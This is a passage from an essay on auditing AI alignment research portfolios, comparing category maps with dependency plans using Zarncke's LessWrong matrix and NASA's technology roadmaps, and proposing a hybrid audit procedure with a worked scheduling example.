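In its advice to research managers, Project Hindsight divided research in technology into general work, such as better transistors or rocket fuels, and restricted work for a narrow purpose, such as a component for one missile's guidance system. About 30% of the technological events it studied were general and 70% were restricted. The results of general work were very likely to be used, but there was a high risk that several groups would do the same work. Restricted work was less likely to be duplicated, and the main danger was that the result wouldn't fit what the engineers needed.

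The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering therefore recommended that researchers in a field plan the work that was cheap and broadly useful, and that the engineers building the system have more say over work that was expensive and had a narrow use.

A category map makes it easy to see that five groups are building similar honesty tests, while a plan makes it easier to see that an expensive monitoring tool won't work with the training system it is meant for. The map is therefore the better guide to cheap work that would be useful under many plans, such as developing new interpretability methods or training more researchers. The plan is more useful when one developer needs a particular result that nobody else is likely to produce.

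Dependencies are also easier to know when the gate is near. If a company plans to decide in six months, its staff already know roughly which model, safeguards and argument they will use. They can check most of the dependencies by asking the people who do the work, and a missing result could stop the release. For AI systems ten years away, nobody knows which architecture developers will use or whether today's plans will still make sense. In that case, a funder would do better to support several quite different approaches than to work out which step of one plan comes first. Undirected research also has more time to produce useful results, although the TRACES timescales come from a period when research may have moved more slowly.

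How much to rely on a dependency map also depends on how much time would be lost if one of its dependencies were wrong. A team that tests an early version every few months and redraws its plan after each test may lose a few months. A funder who commits five years of grants to one map could lose most of that time before discovering the same mistake. If the funder can't revise the grants, spreading them broadly across categories is safer. If the funder can revise them, it makes sense to use the map for the next round of grants and pay early for the experiments most likely to prove it wrong.

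## How can one audit record both categories and order?

A funder can keep a category map for some grants and a plan for others, but then has to correct both whenever a project is delayed or a company changes its mind. A hybrid audit avoids this by recording each project's category and its place in one or more plans. Some existing records nearly do this, and their problems help show what a hybrid audit should contain.

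### Zarncke's matrix and graph

In the summer of 2026, the alignment researcher Gunnar Zarncke posted an overview of the field on the forum LessWrong. He was responding to *PSA*, the post claiming that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligence. He doubted the claim but also wondered whether the research as a whole covers every part of the problem.

He first built a matrix whose rows are research agendas, which he collected from existing maps of the field, an earlier report of his own and searches with a language model. The columns are open problems, such as corrigibility and whether a good safety case means the deployed system is actually safe. In each cell, he recorded the kind of evidence the agenda had produced on the problem, such as theory, simulations or experiments. By contrast, the problem labels in the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety are predictions.

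Four columns were nearly empty. One was coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the idea that an AI system should act on what people would want if they were wiser and better informed. Another was whether an AI system can trust a successor that it can't fully verify. Zarncke pointed out that an empty cell can have several explanations:

- Too few people are working on the problem.
- Someone has dissolved the problem, or nothing depends on it any more.
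- People are working on it under another name.
- The work exists but is unpublished or hard to find.
- He made a mistake when he defined the problem or sorted the evidence.

Only the first is a clear reason to fund more work. A full row can also mislead. Zarncke's own agenda seemed to cover everything, which he attributed to knowing his own work best. He had mostly simulations and no published papers on it, and he advised readers to treat the row as an advertisement.

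He then drew a graph of how the problems depend on each other. This meant trying to turn each problem into a statement that is either true or false, which made him change some of his categories. For example, he split corrigibility into whether people's ability to correct a system survives under pressure and whether the system has captured the checks that are supposed to measure this. A system could pass one test and fail the other, and a single column labelled "corrigibility" would hide the difference.

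In the first version of the graph, CEV had no arrows leading into it and seemed to bypass five other problems. Zarncke suggested that it might be an alternative route to alignment, or an unsolvable problem that people had given up on. On August 22, after feedback from readers, he announced a revised matrix and graph in which CEV was no longer a separate route. He had originally modelled CEV as a black box, so it had no inputs. An auditor who finds a node with no prerequisites should therefore check whether work on it can start now or whether nobody has broken it down yet.

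The graph also came with formal proofs written by an AI model in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. One commenter was unimpressed by the part about debate. The game in the code was so simple that the judge could work out the answer without any debaters. A result about the judge's errors covered only one example, in which both the judge and the verdict were wrong. Another theorem seemed to be a trivial inequality between whole numbers, with variable names borrowed from debate.

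Zarncke accepted most of this. He agreed that the debate result restated a small, finite game and that he shouldn't have presented it as a general theorem. He also agreed that one theorem had a misleading name. But he defended his use of axioms, which are statements the code assumes without proof. Most of them were his proposed answers to the open problems, and he marked them as axioms because he wanted people to check them.

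The proofs add little confidence in the arrows. A computer can confirm that a conclusion follows from an assumption, but someone who knows the research still has to judge whether the assumption is true. The exchange was more useful, because one careful reader found problems the software had missed.

Zarncke's graph has no dates, durations or gates, and its arrows connect problems instead of projects. He also warned that its logical order might not be the order in which to do the research. A funder could use the graph to see which teams should talk to each other, but not to tell whether a result will be late.

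### Dates and missions in NASA's roadmaps

The US space agency went further with dates. NASA (2015) published roadmaps for 15 areas of technology, such as launch propulsion and robotics, looking 20 years ahead. The draft contained more than 1,250 entries for individual technologies, according to NASA's *Notice of Information Collection* (2015). Here is part of an entry from the aeronautics volume:

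| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Category | 15.1.1.3, Reduce weather delays and risks |
| Readiness level | 2 now, with a goal of 6 |
| Depends on | Accurate weather forecasts |
| Needed for | Better efficiency and fewer hazards in US air traffic |
| Enabling or enhancing | Enabling |
| Need date | 2025 |
| Minimum time to mature | 5 years |

"Enabling" means the goal can't be met without the technology, while "enhancing" means the technology would help. A reader can also see that the work had to start by 2020 to be ready in 2025.

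This is close to what an alignment auditor would want, but the dependencies are described only in words. "Accurate weather forecasts" isn't a link to another entry with its own date, so a planner can't use the roadmap to calculate what happens if the forecasts are late. In another entry, on helping pilots keep track of what their aircraft is doing, the dependencies are given as those of whichever technologies are selected later. The dates are also coarse. The first five entries in the volume all have a need date of 2025, the end of the ten-year period for the outcome they support.

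NASA linked the entries in its space technology roadmaps to "design reference missions", outlines of missions it might fly. One technology could serve several missions, much as one alignment result could serve several safety plans. A committee that reviewed part of the roadmaps doubted how useful these links were. According to the National Academies' *NASA Space Technology Roadmaps and Priorities Revisited* (2016), the list included every mission NASA might carry out, not only those it could afford, which made it hard to tell how much a technology was worth. NASA had accepted that the list might be too long and was working on a shorter one. The missions also tended to change when a new president took office.

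Unlike a category table, the roadmaps showed why some categories had no technical content. National Academies quotes the explanation given for some of them, that there was no identified mission need. A reader of the category table alone might have mistaken these for neglected areas.

The committee also had to look across categories to set priorities. It put terrain sensors and the software that chooses a landing site in the same high-priority group as algorithms for docking and onboard navigation. The National Academies lists these under three technology areas, although a spacecraft may need them to work together.

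### Why NASA separated categories from plans

In 2017, NASA began a revision that took the categories out of the roadmaps. According to NASA, the result was a taxonomy with 17 areas based on technical disciplines. Unnumbered examples replaced the individual technology entries, which left no place for need dates or dependencies. *2020 NASA Technology Taxonomy* (Miranda, 2020) calls the taxonomy a "technology dictionary" that groups similar technologies regardless of which mission uses them.

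The agency kept dates in its planning. An editor's note on Heiney's *Technology Roadmaps Reveal Paths to Future Exploration* explains that the taxonomy and a separate Strategic Technology Integration Framework together replaced the roadmaps. Rodgers's *NASA Strategy for Technology Development* describes how different parts of the agency plan in their own ways. The aeronautics directorate sets outcomes for ten-year periods, while the space technology directorate sets outcomes without dates. The human exploration directorate asks experts every year which capabilities are missing, then works out which parts of a mission would become possible if each gap were closed.

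The agency said it made the change to put similar technologies together. It didn't say that the combined format had failed. A good practical argument for the separation is that missions change faster than disciplines. Rodgers gives the example of managing very cold fuels, which the agency has worked on since the 1960s. The technology kept advancing while its intended missions changed. If each change of mission had also moved the work to a new category, the work would have been hard to follow over 60 years.

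Categories change as well, though less often. The agency dissolved its nanotechnology area in 2020 and spread the work across other areas. It needed a separate guide to match the old categories to the new ones in both directions (NASA, 2020). One old category, on low-carbon fuels and new kinds of propulsion, corresponds to at least four new ones, so anyone moving old projects across would have to sort them again by hand.

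Later roadmaps still started from goals. NASA (2023) grouped its space technology under headings such as "Go" and "Land", with outcomes such as landing within 50 metres of a target.

| Record | Dependencies | Dates | Links to plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety | A few, in the prose | None for agendas | None |
| Zarncke's overview | Between problems | None | None |
| NASA, 2015 roadmaps | Described in words | Need date and time to mature | Missions or strategic goals |
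| NASA, 2020 taxonomy | None | None | None |

All four have categories. An alignment auditor could copy the need dates from the 2015 roadmaps and the explicit arrows from Zarncke. Given the 2020 change, it may help to keep the categories and the plans in separate tables with the same project names. When a company drops a plan, the auditor can then delete that plan's links without changing the categories.

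### The procedure, step by step

1. **Choose the gates and the plans.** The auditor picks a few decisions and writes down at least two ways of justifying each one. A short list is better than every plan anyone has proposed, for the reason that the agency's long list of missions was hard to use.

2. **List the projects and sort them.** The list of categories should come from somewhere other than the plans, or it will have the same blind spots. Categories with no projects stay on the list. So does an "other" category, which NASA added to every area in 2020.

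3. **Match projects to claims.** For each plan, the auditor records which claim in the safety argument a project supports. A claim without a project is a gap. A project without a claim stays in the category table.

4. **Record the prerequisites.** The auditor notes what each project needs and whether it needs all of these things or any one of them. It helps to describe the result instead of the method, such as "a monitor that catches 95% of attempts to tamper with rewards". Rodgers reports a similar rule for the yearly survey on human exploration, where experts describe gaps in numbers and leave the solution open.

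5. **Add the dates.** The research team gives a range for how long the work will take. The people responsible for the gate give the decision date, and the auditor works backwards from it to the need-by dates.

6. **Rate each link.** Confidence is high if the safety argument makes no sense without the link, medium if the people doing the work expect to need it, and low if the auditor is guessing. The record should also include who supplied the link and when.

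7. **Report what the record shows.** The report lists empty categories, late results for each gate, projects that several plans need, and projects that no plan needs.

A gap can be closed in several ways. In the 2020 survey that Rodgers describes, experts judged that only 36% of the gaps needed new technology. Their other options included engineering work, more knowledge or a different mission design. For an alignment plan, the equivalent of changing the mission design would be to release the model to fewer people or drop a feature that needs the missing result.

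If a gap needs research, the auditor can record who should do it. The National Academies proposed four labels, adapted from the US Army Research Laboratory. "Lead" means an agency has to do the work itself because nobody else will. "Collaborate" means sharing the work, "watch" means following what others are doing, and "park" means waiting until somebody has defined the need properly. A company might lead on a monitor for its own training system and watch university work on the mathematics of debate.

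### The seven projects with a second plan

The seven-project example had one plan, for general release, which ended at month 21, although the decision was due in month 18. Suppose the company also has a plan for restricted use, in which a few customers work with the model under close monitoring. This plan doesn't need the oversight protocol or the training study. The model audit (E) depends on the honesty tests (A) and the interpretability check (D), and the safety review (G) depends on the audit and the monitoring (F).

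The audit can start in month 8, when the interpretability check is done. It ends in month 12, and the review ends in month 14.

The auditor also finds an eighth project, H, which studies the theory of how goals form during training. Neither plan uses it. The auditor's list of categories also includes security, which has no projects.

This is the auditor's record for the training study (C):

- Category: training
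- Claim: the model stays honest when the company trains it with the oversight protocol
- Needs: A and B, both of them
- Gate: general release, month 18
- Need-by date: month 12
- Duration: 5 to 9 months, most likely 6
- Confidence: high for the link to A, medium for the link to B

The next table combines the records. Each pair of numbers gives the month when the result is expected and the month by which the plan needs it.

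| Project | Category | Likely months (range) | General release: expected / need-by | Restricted use: expected / need-by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Honesty tests | Evaluation | 6 (5–8) | 6 / 6 | 6 / 12 |
| B. Oversight protocol | Oversight | 9 (7–14) | 9 / 6 | Not needed |
| C. Training study | Training | 6 (5–9) | 15 / 12 | Not needed |
| D. Interpretability check | Interpretability | 8 (6–12) | 8 / 12 | 8 / 12 |
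| E. Model audit | Evaluation | 4 (3–5) | 19 / 16 | 12 / 16 |
| F. Monitoring | Monitoring | 7 (5–10) | 7 / 16 | 7 / 16 |
| G. Safety review | Safety cases | 2 (2–3) | 21 / 18 | 14 / 18 |
| H. Theory of goals | Theory | 12 (6–36) | Not needed | Not needed |

The security category is empty, with no project and no claim about it in either plan. This may be a serious gap, because monitoring customers won't help if somebody steals the model, or another department may already handle security. The auditor has to ask which is true, but wouldn't have known to ask from reading the plans alone.

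B, C, E and G share the three-month overrun for general release, but nothing is late for restricted use. The company could therefore approve restricted use in month 18 and decide on general release in month 21.

Projects A, D, E, F and G serve both the restricted plan and the general release plan, while B and C serve only general release. Money spent on the five shared projects is less likely to be wasted if the company changes its plan. But a mistake in one of them could make both plans fail, so the restricted plan would not protect against a flaw in the honesty tests, for example.

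Project H appears only in the category table because no plan needs it. That is no reason to cancel it, since it might lead to a third plan or be useful for a later model. The auditor can ask the team which decision the work might eventually inform, and accept "none yet" as an answer.

"Serves both plans" also needs care. The restricted plan audits the model before the training study, and the general plan audits it afterwards. The auditors can use the same methods both times, but if the study changes the model, they have to repeat the audit and the review. Repeating them adds six months of work but doesn't delay either plan, because the first audit ends in month 12 and the second can't start until month 15.

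A funder would choose different grants depending on the plan. Speeding up the oversight protocol would bring forward only general release. Cutting the interpretability check from eight months to six would move restricted use from month 14 to month 12 but wouldn't make general release any earlier.

General release will be ready in month 17 if every project takes its shortest time and in month 31 if every project takes its longest. For restricted use, the range is months 11 to 20. General release will therefore be on time only if nearly everything goes well, whereas restricted use will be late only if several things go badly. For restricted use to be late, the interpretability check would have to take more than ten months.

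The medium-confidence link is also worth checking. If only the final review needs the oversight protocol, as in pattern two, general release moves back to month 18, so a conversation with the training team might save more time than a grant.

### How much work it takes

An audit of 80 projects has 80 × 79 / 2 = 3,160 pairs that might have a dependency. At five minutes a pair, checking them all would take about 263 hours, or more than six working weeks. If three plans had different links, the auditor might have to check 9,480 pairs. The 1,250 entries in the 2015 roadmaps would give about 780,000 pairs for a single plan.

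The auditor can avoid checking every pair of projects by starting from the gates and working backwards, which leaves out every project that no plan uses. If 30 of the 80 projects serve a plan, there are 435 pairs to check. The auditor can also ask each team what it needs and who will use its results. These 80 conversations would find most of the links people already know about.

It won't find links that neither team has noticed. If an auditor checks 100 of the 3,160 pairs at random and finds no missing links, up to about 90 could still be missing at the usual 95% confidence level. The auditor would do better to check projects with a suspiciously large float, and pairs from different categories whose teams rarely talk.

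The work of recording dependencies is easiest to justify for one company with an important decision coming up. For the whole field, a category map with a few well-checked plans is more realistic than a complete dependency graph.

### Who keeps the record up to date?

NASA planned to revise the roadmaps every four years and the related investment plan every two. The National Academies cites an inspector general's report that the investment plan's revision was late. The committee recommended a new independent review after any significant change to a roadmap, since the agency's direction might change before the next four-year revision.

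Four years between updates would be much too long for AI. OpenAI changed its requirements for training several times between July and November 2026, so a record from June would have had the wrong gates by August. An auditor could instead update the affected entries whenever a decision date moves, a company changes its plan, a project fails, or a team discovers a new prerequisite. The auditor could also check the whole record every three months to catch changes nobody reported.

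Research teams know most about how long their work will take, but they shouldn't make the final judgment about how much it matters. When researchers at the agency scored their own new technologies for the 2016 review, they gave the highest score in almost every case. The National Academies attributed this to understandable bias and a limited view of what was needed elsewhere. An informal look at the 2015 roadmaps also suggested that they overused the word "enabling". Alignment researchers who depend on grants would have the same reason to describe their projects as essential.

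Rodgers recommends an independent office that coordinates the plans without doing the research. That makes sense, though Rodgers worked for the NASA office that does this, and the chapter doesn't compare NASA's results with those of an agency without such an office. In alignment, a funder or a non-profit could play this role. Each plan's owners would confirm its claims and dates, the research teams would supply durations, and the independent editor would settle disagreements about what is essential.

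Getting enough people to read the record may be harder than finding an editor. An early commenter on Zarncke's overview, who had managed similar projects in business, noticed that *PSA* had attracted far more discussion. The commenter wrote that such projects usually start with everyone around a whiteboard arguing about the taxonomy.

### Plans that companies won't publish

NASA is a public agency that has to explain itself to Congress, so its example offers little guidance on secrecy. AI companies have good reasons to keep parts of their plans private, because a list of missing safeguards could help an attacker and release dates are valuable to competitors.

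A company could keep the full record private and let an outside auditor inspect it. The auditor would publish only the number of late results for each gate, their categories, and whether the company had moved the decision or changed its plan in response. Readers would have to trust the auditor, but they would learn more than they do from a list of research areas.

The company could also publish what it needs without explaining why. For example, it could ask for, by June 2027, a way to detect deliberate underperformance in tests for models that can do a month of research. This would give outside researchers a target and a date without revealing the model's architecture or the rest of the safety argument. But outsiders couldn't suggest a different plan that doesn't need the result.

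If a company shares nothing with an auditor, the auditor can still infer its plans from published safety cases and policies. The auditor should record dependencies inferred this way with low confidence, because the company may have changed its plans since publication.

### Filling in boxes without thinking

A more detailed form has more fields that people can fill in without adding useful information. NASA's aeronautics roadmap has an entry on saving time on transoceanic flights that lists 23 minutes as both the current saving and the goal. This may be deliberate, because the aim was to reach a higher readiness level, but the entry doesn't explain it. The 2016 committee also ranked the technology for grabbing asteroids and satellites as a high priority, but complained that its roadmap contained only one research task, with little detail. According to the National Academies, the task's description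 added little to the broader category's description.

An alignment record could fail in the same way if teams copied last quarter's durations, marked every link as "high confidence" and attached each project to the most prestigious plan. The table would then look more rigorous than a category map without being more reliable.

Some of this is preventable. The auditor should accept "unknown" as an answer, because people who can't leave a box empty will make something up. Anyone who marks a project as essential should have to explain what the plan would do without it. The auditor can also pick a few links each quarter and ask the teams at both ends about them separately. If the training team has never heard of the protocol it supposedly needs, either the record is wrong or the teams have a problem.

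The audit record should keep old estimates after the results arrive. If a team's projects usually take ten months when it estimates six, the auditor can then question its next six-month estimate. The auditor can also check whether links marked "high" turn out to be real more often than links marked "low".

The people maintaining the record should also check whether it is useful. If, after a year, nobody has changed a grant, a deadline or a plan because of it, they could go back to a category map and spend the time saved on research.

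### Which parts are established?

Most parts of such an audit are established practice in other fields. Project managers match categories of work to a schedule, safety engineers link evidence to claims, and NASA recorded when it would need technologies and linked them to many possible missions.

The combined audit is an untested proposal. NASA planned its own missions, whereas an alignment auditor would link research by independent groups to the competing plans of several companies, and the groups may not want to serve any of those plans. There is also no evidence yet on how well auditors can rate their confidence in a link, or whether two auditors would draw roughly the same graph. Rating the importance of a step requires more guesswork, so the procedure makes it optional.

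In a small first trial, one company could choose a decision due in about six months, two plans and around 20 projects, which makes about 190 pairs of projects. Two auditors would each fill in a hybrid record without seeing the other's work, while a third made only a category table. All three would recommend how to spend the same small budget and predict which results would be late. After the decision, the company could compare the predictions with what happened, count the hours each auditor spent, and see how many arrows the two hybrid records had in common.
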